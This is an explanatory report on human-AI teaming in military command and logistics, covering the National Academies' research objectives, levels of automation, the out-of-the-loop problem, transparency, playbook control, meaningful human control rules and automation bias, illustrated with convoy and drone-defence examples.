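The committee suggested that AI might coordinate a team by prioritizing messages, warning about conflicting goals or even choosing the team's members. It also wanted researchers to develop a human-AI language, partly because ordinary language is ambiguous, which is why pilots already use short codes. Language models have made such a language less urgent, but an instruction such as "keep the tanker back" can still mean two different things.

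### Training and preparation

Human teams train in several ways that might suit human-AI teams. In procedural training, they repeat a standard task. In cross-training, members learn each other's jobs. In perturbation training, an instructor disrupts the task, for example by taking away a tanker halfway through an exercise, so that the team has to adapt. Perturbation training has sometimes worked better than cross-training, but the National Academies committee did not assume that results from human teams would apply to human-AI teams.

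The National Academies recommended training people with AI that is sometimes wrong. A planner who has practiced only with correct maps of enemy defenses has had no reason to learn to spot an outdated one. Training should also correct people's expectations, because many want an AI teammate to be at least as good as a human one.

Designers need to prepare too, by studying where people will use the system. The National Academies committee describes software that matched human specialists at detecting diabetic eye disease in controlled tests but was unusable in clinics in Thailand because of conditions its developers discovered only there. Even a system that works at first can become less accurate as the world changes, a problem engineers call concept drift. The committee therefore wanted the Air Force to create an AI maintenance workforce, like the one for aircraft, to look after the data and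 decide when a model needs retraining.

### The 57 research objectives

The committee turned the gaps it had found into 57 research objectives.

| Subject | Objectives | Example of a question |
|---|---|---|
| Team models and measures | 4 | How quickly can an AI system resolve uncertainty? |
| Team processes | 2 | Can software coordinate a team? |
| Situation awareness | 7 | How much should an AI system know about its human teammates? |
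| Transparency and explanation | 9 | What do people need to know about a learning system, and when? |
| Interaction | 9 | How should people and AI share a task? |
| Trust | 6 | How does trust change over time? |
| Bias | 5 | How do human and machine biases affect each other? |
| Training | 6 | Which methods for human teams also work with AI? |
| Design and testing | 9 | How well does a team perform when its AI reaches its limits? |

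The National Academies committee also sorted the objectives into near term (one to five years), middle term (six to ten) and far term (up to 15), with basic and readily achievable work first. For transparency, near-term work covers what information people need and how to display it, while far-term work includes whether machines could benefit from people's explanations. The committee did not rank all the objectives because it considered them all important.

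In one objective, the committee proposes measuring how long an AI system takes to resolve uncertainty about the situation, its role or the plan, and dividing that by the time available. If the planner has 120 minutes and the software needs 12 to establish which tankers can fly, the ratio is 0.1. If it needs 100 minutes, the ratio is 0.83, and she has 20 minutes left to use the answer. The committee wanted the maximum acceptable ratio to be much less than 1. The ratio is more informative than accuracy alone, since a perfect answer at 3:55 would be almost worthless to her.

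Under another objective, the National Academies propose an "over-promise rate", the share of relevant situations in which a system does less than people expect of it. If software falls short of expectations in 30 of 200 planning tasks, its rate is 15 percent. Suppose 20 of those failures happened because planners expected it to track crews' rest hours, which it was not designed to do. Telling them this could cut the rate to 5 percent without changing the software. The measure discourages exaggerated sales claims, but a product sold with no promises would get a perfect score, so buyers would also need to measure how useful it is.

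In their objective on training platforms, the National Academies call for simulated tasks in which people and AI can work together. They suggest adapting existing video games so that researchers don't have to build everything themselves.

### Teammate or tool

*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) traces the long-standing idea of the computer as a colleague to J. C. R. Licklider, who wanted people to think with a computer as they would with a colleague whose skills complemented their own. In his division of labor, however, people set the goals and evaluated the results while the computer did the routine work, so many people would call it a tool.

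Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, made the case for tools at the committee's workshop, in a talk called *Human-Centered AI* (2021). He argued that only people can be liable for what a system does, and that designers should use what computers do differently from people, such as searching huge databases. He proposed calling such systems supertools, tele-bots (machines that people operate from a distance, such as Mars rovers) or active appliances. He also argued that more automation need not mean less human control. A digital camera, for example, can focus automatically while the photographer still decides what to photograph and when.

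Elsewhere, Shneiderman warned that the word "teammate" could mislead and disappoint users. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Can AI Make the Team*, objects that calling AI a partner treats it as human. He says people must consider a human partner's feelings, but with AI only the answers matter.

The committee saw merit in Shneiderman's arguments and agreed with him that giving AI human-like features is misleading. It also conceded that the AI of the time fell well short of being a good teammate. But it kept the word "teammate" because it wanted designers to aim for what good teammates do, such as adapting to changes and covering for each other. It also argued that more capable systems need more coordination. It said teammates don't have to be human, since armed forces have long worked with animals, and don't need equal authority.

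Both sides therefore want people in charge, and they disagree mostly about the effects of calling software a teammate. Thinking of planning software this way may lead a designer to make it warn the planner, unasked, that a crew has been awake too long, but a planner who hears it called a teammate may assume it will give that warning even if nobody built the function. The idea seems more useful to designers than to users, so a developer could reasonably design for teamwork and then describe the product to officers in plain terms, including what it doesn't do.

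The dispute over whether AI should be treated as a tool or a teammate has continued. Bruni et al., who build such systems, call it "quite sterile" and prefer the metaphor of a sidekick. A collection of essays, *Should we Make AI More Tool-like or Teammate-Like?* (2025), took up the question again after AI's recent successes. According to *What's in a Name?* (2026), a study of how labels affect people's acceptance of AI, use of the term "teammate" has grown faster than the evidence about it. *AI as Teammate or Tool?* (Samu, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a review that includes uses in healthcare, describes a "fluency trap" that often inflates trust without improving decisions. This supports Shneiderman's warning, because a language model is fluent enough to seem like a colleague whatever its makers call it.

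### Whether a theory has to come first

In *'Human-AI Teaming' – Review of the National Academies of Science Report*, the philosopher Ryan Quandt (2023) argued that the committee hadn't explained what a team is. The committee says that a team's performance is more than the sum of its members' performances and that members are interdependent, but it never defines interdependence. Quandt describes a person who sits at a station and does as she is told, without knowing that she is contributing to a goal or working with anyone. She has a role, but she isn't part of a team in any meaningful sense.

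Quandt thinks a theory of teaming needs to include shared intent and mutual awareness. Each member must know its own task, know that the others know theirs, know that the others know it knows its own, and so on without end. He also points out that teaming can create new uncertainty. If planning software does something unexpected, the planner has to decide whether the software is improvising well or malfunctioning. He concludes that a mathematical, behavioral and physical model of human-machine teams is an essential first step.

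Quandt is right that the definition is loose, and a tester would struggle to use it to decide whether a given system belongs to a team. The committee partly anticipated his criticism when it complained that existing models only describe teams and asked for ones that predict their performance. But Quandt doesn't supply such a model, and other work probably doesn't have to wait for one. Trainers improved human teams for decades without a complete theory, and researchers can measure how long a planner takes to correct a bad schedule without first defining mutual awareness.

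### The Navy's shorter list

The US Navy had a more practical complaint, which was that nobody could pursue 57 objectives at once. It held a workshop at the Naval Information Warfare Center Pacific for 23 experts, including specialists in human factors (how people work with equipment), computer scientists and active-duty sailors. As Wong, Chiou and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming for the U.S. Navy*, report, they settled on five priorities:

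- Near term: ways to measure how effective a human-AI team is.
- Near term: testbeds, which are simulated settings for experiments with such teams.
- Middle term: better ways for people and AI to share tasks.
- Far term: AI that is aware of its human teammates.
- Far term: development teams that combine several disciplines.

Measures and testbeds come first because most other research needs them, though the participants noted that someone must first decide what to measure and why. The workshop put mixed development teams in the far term partly because they involve organizational changes, though a navy could hire a psychologist much sooner. The list isn't an entirely independent check on the committee's work, because Erin Chiou belonged to the committee and helped write the Navy paper.

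Wong and colleagues also explain why the Navy cares about how people first encounter a system. When developers gave military users a poorly tested AI prototype, the users distrusted it immediately, and they still distrusted it after two weeks of use and several software updates. Training can give people a more accurate first impression. Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory showed a small group images that a classifier had labeled correctly and incorrectly. Afterwards, the participants could predict how the classifier would perform, which is part of the committee's first condition.

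### What depended on weak AI

The report assumed that AI would remain inadequate on its own in many complex and novel situations "for the foreseeable future". The committee's reasons were that AI failed outside its training data, had trouble recognizing objects and language, contained hidden biases and had no model of cause and effect. It thought even future generations of AI were highly unlikely to handle unstructured military problems in the time available.

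This is out of date as a general statement about AI. As of late 2026, leading models can work for hours on unfamiliar software tasks and have solved research problems that no person had solved. A current model could read a message about the broken tanker, ask which crews are rested, write a program to compare schedules, and explain its choice.

This doesn't prove that a model could safely run the air operations center. A computer can check a mathematical proof or test a program, but nobody can check a plan against an enemy's response until the enemy responds. Opponents also hide information and try to deceive the software. The case for caution now rests more on how little evidence there is that models are reliable in war than on a general inability of models to deal with anything new.

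| Point in the report | What it depends on | How it stands in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI can't reason about causes or unfamiliar problems | Weak AI | Out of date as a general claim |
| AI can't use language well or grasp basic ideas about teamwork | Weak AI | Largely out of date |
| Data can be biased or outdated, and opponents can exploit this | How AI learns and what it is told | Still a problem |
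| People notice faults late and lose skills they don't use | Human limits | Still a problem |
| People should have authority because they are responsible | Law and ethics | Unaffected by better AI |

Better AI can make the human limits matter more. If the planner's software produces one schedule a day and one in 20 is faulty, she will deal with a fault about every three weeks. If only one in 2,000 is faulty, she will see a fault every five and a half years on average, with roughly a 30 percent chance of seeing any during a two-year posting. The second system is far safer overall, but she will get almost no practice at correcting it.

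Better AI also makes it harder for the team to outperform the software. Suppose the planner fixes 60 percent of faulty schedules but makes 4 percent of good ones worse. If the software gets 700 of 1,000 schedules right, she fixes 180 and spoils 28, which leaves 852 good ones. If it gets 950 right, she fixes 30 and spoils 38, which leaves 942, so the team does slightly worse than the software alone even though her skill hasn't changed. Experiments have to establish whether real teams outperform their software, but the committee's third condition, that people decide accurately with the AI's input, becomes harder to meet as the AI improves.

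The planner's responsibility is a good reason for her to keep the authority to change a schedule, but it isn't a reason to use that authority often.

### Work on the objectives since 2022

Researchers have taken up several of the objectives. *Research Needs in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Smith, Amatya and colleagues, 2024), co-written by committee member Nancy Cooke, analyzed which features testbeds should have. On training, *Teaming Up With an AI Agent* (2026) examined whether people can efficiently learn the skills they need to work with AI agents. The Dutch co-learning experiments, in which better understanding didn't improve the team's performance, addressed a similar question.

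Another committee member, Cleotilde Gonzalez, works on software that learns to predict one person's decisions. Her work is relevant to the objective of making AI aware of its teammates and to Blaha's idea of giving machines a model of their user. Gonzalez told Carnegie Mellon University that such a model may at first predict someone's choices little better than chance, but improves as it observes more of them. Planning software might therefore need to collect data on an officer's decisions for some time before its predictions about her were useful, and would have to start again with her replacement.

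Aerospace America reports that an April 2025 Air Force doctrine note makes human-machine teaming the service's approach to using AI. That June, a combat training squadron at Nellis Air Force Base tried out AI software that helps battle managers work out which actions are possible, permissible and desirable. Such exercises can show whether AI speeds up a particular task, but the committee also wanted to know how teams change over months, as members rotate and developers update the software.

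Research on that question is still limited. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, reviewed experiments with people and AI agents and found the field fragmented. Many studies examine one phase of a team's development or one problem, such as trust, and don't address the team's need to adapt. An air operations center runs day and night throughout a campaign, and its staff may have to adapt to several versions of the same software.

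## Dividing the work and keeping people able to intervene

An officer can correct a plan in time only if she still understands the situation when the software makes a mistake. Her understanding depends largely on which parts of the job the designers gave to the software. Researchers describe this division by level of automation, meaning how much of a given function the machine performs.

### Four functions, each with its own setting

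Early scales of automation had a single dimension, from fully manual to fully automatic. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published a model that split the work into four functions: acquiring information, analyzing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. These roughly match Boyd's observe, orient, decide and act. Designers can automate each function to a different degree, so describing how automated a system is may take four ratings.

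A brigade's logistics officer might have to send ten fuel trucks to a battalion 60 kilometers away, on roads that enemy drones watch. The brigade could set up her software in two ways.

| Function | Lower setting | Higher setting |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Software collects camera images and reports for every road | The same |
| Analyzing it | Software estimates the risk on each road and shows the reports behind each estimate | Software estimates the risk and shows one figure for the route it prefers |
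| Selecting a decision | The officer compares the roads and picks one | Software picks the route, and the officer has two minutes to veto it |
| Carrying it out | The officer sends the route to the drivers | Software sends the route and redirects the trucks on the way |

At the lower setting, she might spend 25 minutes on each convoy, and by the end she knows why she rejected the southern road. At the higher setting, she reads a notification, usually does nothing, and returns to her other work within a minute.

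The model doesn't cover who decides what makes a route good. *AI in Future C2* (Bakken, Lund-Kordahl and Bjurström, 2023) separates automation, which standardizes and speeds up a decision, from autonomy, which it defines as the AI's influence on how the outcome is valued. The convoy software could do all the calculations using the officer's own view of how many hours of delay are worth accepting to put one fewer truck at risk. Or it could let her choose the road but rank the options by a formula she has never seen. The second program is less automated but has more influence on how the outcome is valued.

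Some researchers reject such scales, arguing that they treat people and machines as interchangeable and assume a fixed division of work. Endsley, who chaired the National Academies committee, and the engineer David Kaber reply that levels can change from moment to moment and that the scales give the vague word "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning. The critics have a point about interchangeability. When software takes over choosing a route, the officer gets the new task of checking its choice, which none of the four functions describes. But researchers need a common scale to compare experiments, and this one has worked well.

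### How an officer falls out of the loop

For six weeks, the software runs at the higher setting without an accident. Then a camera on the northern road freezes. The software keeps treating the camera's last image, which shows an empty road, as current. It sends the trucks that way, towards a stretch where drones have started attacking vehicles.

The officer's trouble started weeks earlier, when she stopped choosing routes and became less engaged in the task. She worked on her ammunition accounts instead, which was sensible because armed forces automate work partly to free people for other jobs.

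Her situation awareness is poorer because she no longer compares the roads. She hasn't looked at the northern road tonight, doesn't know what the alternatives were, and can't easily picture where the trucks will be in 20 minutes. The display makes this worse by showing one risk figure without its source.

She therefore detects the fault late. People are most likely to miss events that are rare, unexpected and inconspicuous, and a frozen picture of an empty road looks the same as a live one.

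Finally, she is slow to take over. She has to find out what went wrong, where the trucks are and which other roads are open, and then do by hand a job she hasn't done for six weeks.

These delays add up. If the trucks travel at 30 kilometers per hour and the last turn-off is 9 kilometers ahead, she has 18 minutes to redirect them. At the lower setting, she might take three minutes to notice the old image, one to choose another road and four to reach the drivers, for a total of eight. At the higher setting, she might take ten minutes to notice the image, five to understand the situation and four to reach the drivers. That totals 19 minutes, by which time the trucks have passed the turn-off.

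The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation". As automation becomes more advanced, an organization depends more on a person when the automation fails, but that person is less likely to have kept the necessary skills. When the failure happens, that person's workload also jumps from almost nothing to more than they can handle. The software can also be out of the loop, in Blaha's sense, if a driver radios the officer about a blocked road and nobody updates the software.

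### What the experiments found

In a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, Linda Onnasch and her colleagues found that more automation improved performance on routine work and, less clearly, reduced workload. But it also reduced people's situation awareness and made them perform worse after the automation failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. The harm was most likely when the automation went beyond analyzing information to selecting actions.

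The National Academies committee reached similar conclusions from its own reading of the research. Software that gathers and combines information helps people a great deal and rarely makes them lose track of events. Correct recommendations also help, but wrong ones lead people to do worse than they would have alone, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking for themselves. Recommendations can also slow people down, since a careful officer has to compare them with the evidence and other options. Software that carries out actions works well for repetitive manual jobs, but people lose track of events if it lines up many tasks in advance or steers something continuously.

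Software that generates options reduces people's engagement more than software that helps them choose among options they already have. Software that critiques a person's plan or lets them explore "what if?" questions doesn't bias their decisions in the same way, because they stay involved. Using software to process information also carries some risk. When it draws a box around a suspected vehicle, people do well if the box is in the right place but badly if it isn't. When it filters out information it classifies as irrelevant, people may find it harder to predict what will happen next.

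For the convoy, this suggests that the software should combine the reports, let the officer draft a route and then check it for flaws. This is close to the virtual analyst Kerbusch and colleagues proposed in 2018. This arrangement would save her less time than the higher setting, and whether that matters depends on how often the software fails.

Let f be the share of convoys for which the software chooses a bad route, g the gain from the higher setting on each good one, and l the extra loss it causes on each bad one, because the officer steps in too late. The higher setting is worthwhile if

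(1 − f) · g > f · l

or, put another way, if l is less than (1 − f)/f times g. With one bad route in 200, the limit is 199 times. Counting only the officer's time, g is 24 minutes, so the extra loss on each bad route would have to be worth less than about 80 hours of her work. Few commanders would value a burning fuel truck and its driver so low. With one bad route in 2,000, the limit rises to about 800 hours, so more reliable software does strengthen the case for automation. However, l will probably rise too, since the officer gets less practice at rescuing convoys. The enemy also influences f, and may wait to attack the cameras until the brigade depends on them.

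Most of the automation in these older experiments had fixed functions. A current AI model might detect that an image hadn't changed for hours and alert the officer. That would remove much of the delay in detecting this fault, but not in detecting faults the model can't recognize. People still direct their attention elsewhere when a machine is doing the work, however new the software is. There seems to be little evidence yet on how well officers recover when a system built on a modern model fails after working well for months.

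Newer experiments look more at how people and software share a task. In a doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, Verhagen (2026) varied how much people and software agents depended on each other in simulated tasks. The results provide initial evidence that people judge an agent's reliability more accurately when they carry out actions jointly with it. An officer who builds routes with the software may therefore learn its weaknesses sooner than one who only receives finished routes. In morally sensitive situations, participants also preferred being more involved to giving the agent more autonomy. People might prefer this even where the agent decides better.

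### Transparency and explanation

One remedy is to show people what the software is doing. Verhagen distinguishes transparency, which means disclosing information about the system, from explanation, which means clarifying it. A transparent display would show the logistics officer that the newest image of the northern road is six hours old. From an explanation, she would learn that the software avoided the southern road because a bridge there can't carry full fuel trucks.

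The National Academies committee also distinguishes transparency from explanation by timing. Transparency supports situation awareness while the system is working. People usually get explanations before they approve a plan or after the action, because they can't absorb much reasoning while they are busy. The two overlap, since many transparent displays include a short reason for what the system is doing.

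A 2022 review of 15 studies by Wickens and colleagues found good support for the idea that transparency reduces the harm from being out of the loop. In a 2016 experiment by Joseph Mercado and colleagues, participants planned missions for several uncrewed vehicles using software that recommended plans, some of them wrong. When the display added the software's reasoning, participants correctly accepted its plans 11 percent more often and correctly rejected them 12 percent more often. When it also added projections and uncertainty, correct acceptance rose by only another 2 percent, but correct rejection rose by another 14 percent. This extra information therefore helped mostly when the software was wrong, which is when the officer with the frozen camera needs help.

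The effect on workload is less clear. Mercado and colleagues found that participants reported no increase in workload, and several other teams found the same. In another experiment, information about uncertainty raised workload, although people also took over from the automation more successfully. Too much information can make some people perform worse.

Even a detailed display helps only someone who is looking at it. The officer's screen may show the age of the image in large type, but she could miss it while working on her ammunition accounts. The committee therefore called for ways to detect situations that a system can't handle and alert a person to them. For the convoy, an alarm that sounds when any camera image is more than an hour old would be crude but probably more useful than a well-designed display.

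Explanations take more time. Early expert systems explained their answers by printing the chain of rules they had followed, and critics have called these explanations soliloquies. Language models make it much easier for an officer to ask about only the part she needs. But the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so an officer can't count on reading how a model reached its answer.

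Military secrecy can also limit what the software explains. The software may avoid a road because of an intercepted radio message that the logistics officer isn't cleared to know about, and it can then give her only a partial reason or none. The committee found no research on how this affects people.

Verhagen found that people took on greater moral responsibility when an agent explained the possible consequences of a decision. If the software warns an officer that the quickest route passes a crowded market where a drone might attack her trucks, she can't easily treat the choice of route as a technical one.

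Specialists disagree about when people should get this information. Christopher Miller, a member of the committee, has argued that people in a fast fight are too busy to evaluate an AI system, so they need to learn about it in training and planning beforehand and in reviews afterwards. Endsley and others think live information matters more when systems learn, because an officer's training goes out of date when the software changes. Each position seems right for some kinds of information. A trainer can teach an officer in advance that the software treats the last image from each camera as current, but only a live display can show her that a camera has frozen. If developers update the software overnight, she needs a brief account of what it will do differently before she sends the next convoy.

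### Moving tasks between people and software

The level of automation a brigade uses can change over time. In adaptable automation the person changes it, while in adaptive automation the system does, for example after a fixed period, at a critical event or when the person's performance drops.

The US Air Force uses adaptive automation in fighter aircraft. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System takes control when a jet is about to hit the ground. A National Academies committee credits the system with saving several lives, though it may also make pilots complacent. Its trigger is unusually clear, and almost any pilot would want the same response. A headquarters rarely has such a clear trigger. Software that took over route planning whenever an officer seemed overloaded might do so just as she was working out that a road was dangerous.

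In experiments, periods of manual work have lowered overall workload, increased engagement during those periods and helped people retain their skills. The logistics officer could plan every tenth convoy herself. If she sends 20 a week, this would take her 48 extra minutes, which is a small amount of time for keeping in practice. It would help less with her awareness of the other 18. Kaber and Endsley found in 2004 that the level of automation mainly affects situation awareness, while the proportion of time under automation mainly affects workload.

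In a 2021 review of studies comparing the two approaches, Gloria Calhoun found that adaptable automation generally had better results for workload and task performance, and that people generally preferred it, but she cautioned that there were few studies. A person who changes the level of automation herself knows that it has changed and can prepare. But changing it is an extra task, and she may be too busy to do it when she most needs help. Miller and colleagues have recommended combining the approaches. For example, the software might offer to take over routine convoys when several requests arrive at once, and the officer could accept with one key.

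### Playbook control

In playbook control, which Miller developed, a person picks a predefined plan, adjusts it and lets the software work out the rest within the plan's limits. Similarly, a sports coach can call a play without telling every player where to run, because the team has already learned it.

The brigade might have a play called "resupply under drone threat". A drone scouts the road ahead, and the trucks leave five minutes apart and stop under cover if the drone detects anything. The logistics officer calls the play, names the battalion and the deadline, and rules out the northern road. The software then picks departure times and stopping places. She can also specify the order of the trucks if she has more time, or leave every setting at its default if she has less.

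This takes much less work than programming each step, and the officer decides more than she would if she gave the software only a goal. Everyone also knows what the play should look like. If the trucks leave two minutes apart, she can see that something is wrong without understanding how the software calculates routes.

Tests of Playbook control have found lower workload, even in unpredictable conditions and when the plays didn't fit the situation well. Later studies found that it also worked when several people controlled several drones. The National Academies committee still wanted research on its effect on situation awareness, because a play lines up many actions in advance, which can make people lose track of events. For example, an officer who has called four plays at once may not know which stage each has reached.

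When the committee wrote its report, nobody had combined plays with advanced AI based on deep learning. Language models could plausibly make plays easier to use by turning a spoken order into a play with the right settings and reading it back for confirmation. Plays could also limit what a model does, letting it fill in the details of an approved plan but not invent a new kind of operation.

### When approval is only formal

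All these remedies try to preserve meaningful human control. In a paper for a NATO symposium, Karel van den Bosch, who led the Dutch co-learning experiments, and his co-author Roelofs argued that military planning support can weaken an officer's control even when she still formally makes the decision.

The convoy shows how this could happen. The road network allows 40 routes, and the software shows the officer the best three. It has dropped every southern route because of a week-old report of a landslide that engineers have since cleared. She studies the three carefully, rejects two for good reasons and approves the last. The record will show that a qualified officer made the decision, but she had no part in eliminating the other 37 routes. The experiments on option generation also matter so much for staff work because a headquarters can insist that an officer make every decision and still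 leave her with little influence if software does all the analysis.

A brigade could test for this by occasionally giving the software a false report and checking whether officers with good reason to choose a different route find one. If they almost always approve one of the software's three routes, their approval adds very little.

According to *Meaningful Human Control in Information Warfare*, the NATO Science and Technology Organization's summary of that symposium, the event drew 180 participants and tried to separate the fear of "killer robots" from the difficulties caused by the speed and complexity of modern warfare. The symposium treated human control as essential to interpreting data and coordinating operations. This view is wider than the usual debate about who fires a weapon, and it fits the convoy better because the convoy's software never fires anything.

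### NATO's report on meaningful human control

A research group called HFM-330 wrote NATO's main study of the subject, the NATO Science and Technology Organization's *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems*. Its cover date is December 2025, and the organization released it on January 14, 2026. The group distinguishes forms of control by when people exercise it, who exercises it and what they control:

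- People can exercise control in real time or beforehand. The logistics officer can veto a route tonight, or the brigade can set a rule last month that the software must ignore images more than an hour old.
- One person can hold control, or several can share it. The officer who approves the route, the engineer who maintains the cameras and the commander who allowed the higher setting all influence what happens to the trucks.
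- Control can be direct or indirect. A driver steers a truck directly, while the officer influences its path through the software.

Control beforehand is attractive when events move too fast for a veto. A rule about old images would have kept the convoy off the northern road. But control beforehand works only for problems that somebody foresaw. Sharing control helps, because a camera engineer may foresee what a logistics officer wouldn't, but sharing also makes it harder to say afterwards who was responsible.

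The NATO group concluded that meaningful human control depends on a whole system of people, machines and organizations, rather than on a feature that a developer can install, and that it needs attention throughout an AI system's life, GovConExec reports. Michael Boardman and David McNeish of Britain's defense laboratory address the same theme in their symposium paper, *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*. The NATO group presents 17 possible methods, including design guidelines, measures of situation awareness and training for organizations. A "holistic bowtie model" relates methods for individuals and their machines to methods for organizations and societies. The group says that no solution works everywhere, according to the news site Nordic Defence Sector, and hopes that others will develop the methods further.

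A list of 17 possibilities is a reasonable start, but a brigade that can afford only two would need a way to measure control to know which work best. Verhagen developed one from experts' knowledge, using objective and subjective indicators of traceability, which roughly means that an outcome can be traced to a person who understood the system and their own responsibility for it. For the convoy, an evaluator might ask the officer what the software's risk figure was based on and compare her answer with the data. If she approved the route without knowing that the figure relied on a camera, the evaluator would rate her control as low even if the trucks arrived safely.

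### The US rule and the 2026 proposals

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the US military's rule on autonomy in weapons, was last revised in 2023 and requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It doesn't require a person to approve every engagement. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. Some flexibility makes sense, because the level of judgment appropriate for defending a ship against missiles may be far too little for a strike in a city. But without a clear definition, an officer can't easily tell when a system fails to meet the standard.

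In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that would put the rule into law and define it. People would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene or shut it down, and take manual control if it fails. The system would have to give them adequate data for monitoring and keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets. The draft would also forbid using AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, though not in choosing nuclear targets. The committee largely endorsed autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. As of July 2026, the text was still a committee draft.

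These requirements would help, but most of them concern equipment. The convoy software at its higher setting has a veto button, and a brigade could add monitoring data and a full log without making the officer any more likely to notice the frozen camera within 18 minutes. The draft addresses this problem more directly when it asks the Pentagon's testing office to check that systems work in realistic conditions against adaptive opponents. Testers could then measure how long officers take to detect a fault and recover. But the Arms Control Association points out that the Pentagon had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

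The draft would also create a database of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. The aviation industry has learned a great deal from such records, and this one could begin to provide the missing evidence on how often and how late people catch the mistakes of modern systems.

In June, President Trump directed the military and national security agencies to speed up their use of AI (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in the autumn, and an internal memo then set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The people who set up the command will need to know which systems the rules cover. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*,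 argues that the existing definitions need an update because people still can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Planning software is even harder to classify, since it can determine which targets an officer considers without being part of any weapon.

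## Why people over-trust machine recommendations

An officer can give a decision her full attention and still accept a wrong answer because she relies on the software instead of checking for herself. This automation bias can affect someone who is looking straight at the evidence, whereas the out-of-the-loop problem affects people who have stopped following a task.

### Two errors and their opposite

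Suppose a sergeant protects an airfield against drones. Radar and cameras detect everything that flies nearby, software labels each object as threatening or harmless, and the sergeant decides which ones to jam.

An operator's software labels a courier drone carrying blood to the base hospital as a threat, and she jams it although its flight plan is open on her other screen. This is an error of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong recommendation. Later, a small drone flies in low along a line of trees. The software doesn't flag it and she does nothing, although one of her cameras shows it clearly. This is an error of omission, in which a person overlooks something the machine failed to detect. In the talk *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, Stein (2026) warns that safety reviewers treat the absence of a warning as evidence even when it only reflects the limits of what the system can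 detect.

People can also ignore good machine advice, a tendency researchers call algorithm aversion. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) give the example of the US cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They say the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) blames how the contractor developed the software, and argues that even a well-trained crew could have struggled to process the system's data in combat. If he is right, the crew may not have received clear advice.

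Calibrated trust avoids both faults because it matches the system's reliability in the situation at hand. The sergeant's software may label large drones almost perfectly at noon but small ones badly at dusk. If she knew only that it was 95 percent accurate overall, she wouldn't know when to look more closely.

The National Academies committee considered calibrating trust too narrow a goal for a team. It wanted researchers to study how the organization around an AI system affects trust, whether being able to direct the system matters, and how trust changes over time in larger groups. It also wanted measures that separate distrust from a lack of trust. A sergeant who distrusts the software after seeing it label a friendly helicopter as hostile will probably be harder to convince than one who has never used it.

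### Why people defer to the machine

Workload and time pressure are the most obvious causes. The sergeant can study each object when she gets three an hour, but at 200 an hour she has 18 seconds for each, and accepting the label may be the only way to keep up. Armed forces often buy such software because their people have too much to do, so the users who need it most may be too busy to check it properly.

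A good record also makes people check less. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. Checking less is partly sensible, because if the software mislabels one object in 500 and each check takes a minute, the sergeant will spend on average more than eight hours on checks for every mistake she finds. But skipping checks is still risky, because she can't know in advance which mistakes will matter.

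People also anchor on the first answer they see and adjust too little from it. The National Academies committee describes people who read the AI's recommendation and then gather information to agree or disagree with it. A blurred image of a drone with a box underneath could show a bomb or a medical delivery. After reading "threat" from the AI, the sergeant will more easily see a bomb.

Responsibility can be shared so widely that nobody feels much of it. The sergeant may assume the developers tested the software thoroughly, while the developers assume she will catch its mistakes. Following an approved system is also easier to defend afterwards than overruling it. Kahn and colleagues add that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcome is the same. That gives the sergeant a reason to do nothing when the software makes no recommendation.

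### Why a human check is not independent

Armed forces often count on a human reviewer as a second safeguard. This works best when the reviewer judges the case without knowing what the AI concluded. The National Academies committee found that people instead use the AI's answer as one of the inputs to their own, so they aren't "independent adjudicators" of its recommendations.

Suppose the airfield's software mislabels 10 percent of objects, or 100 in every 1,000. If e is the software's error rate and d is the share of errors that the sergeant catches, the share of wrong labels that remain is

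e × (1 − d)

Suppose a reviewer checks labels produced by software that gets 10 percent of them wrong. If she catches 80 percent of the errors, 2 percent of the labels remain wrong. If seeing the software's answer first cuts her detection rate to 30 percent, 7 percent remain wrong. To get back to 2 percent without changing how she works, the developers would have to cut the software's error rate to less than 3 percent.

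| How the sergeant reviews 1,000 labels | Errors she catches | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|
| She doesn't review them | 0 of 100 | 100 |
| She judges each object before seeing its label | 80 of 100 | 20 |
| She sees the label first | 30 of 100 | 70 |
| She judges first, but 40 of the errors come from outdated information that she also relies on | 48 of 100 | 52 |

The last row shows a limit of independent judgment. If the sergeant and the software both use a month-old list of enemy drone types, she will make the same 40 mistakes on her own. She still catches 80 percent of the other 60, but 52 of the 100 errors get through.

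Experiments support the general point, though not these exact figures. The National Academies committee cites three studies in which people were 30 to 60 percent more likely to err when the AI gave wrong advice than when it gave none. The committee doesn't say whether this increase is relative or in percentage points. If it is relative, the sergeant would miss 26 to 32 percent of errors instead of 20 percent, leaving about 3 percent of labels wrong. If it is in percentage points, 5 to 8 percent of labels would remain wrong. In another study, air traffic controllers did better alone than with an imperfect system for predicting conflicts between aircraft.

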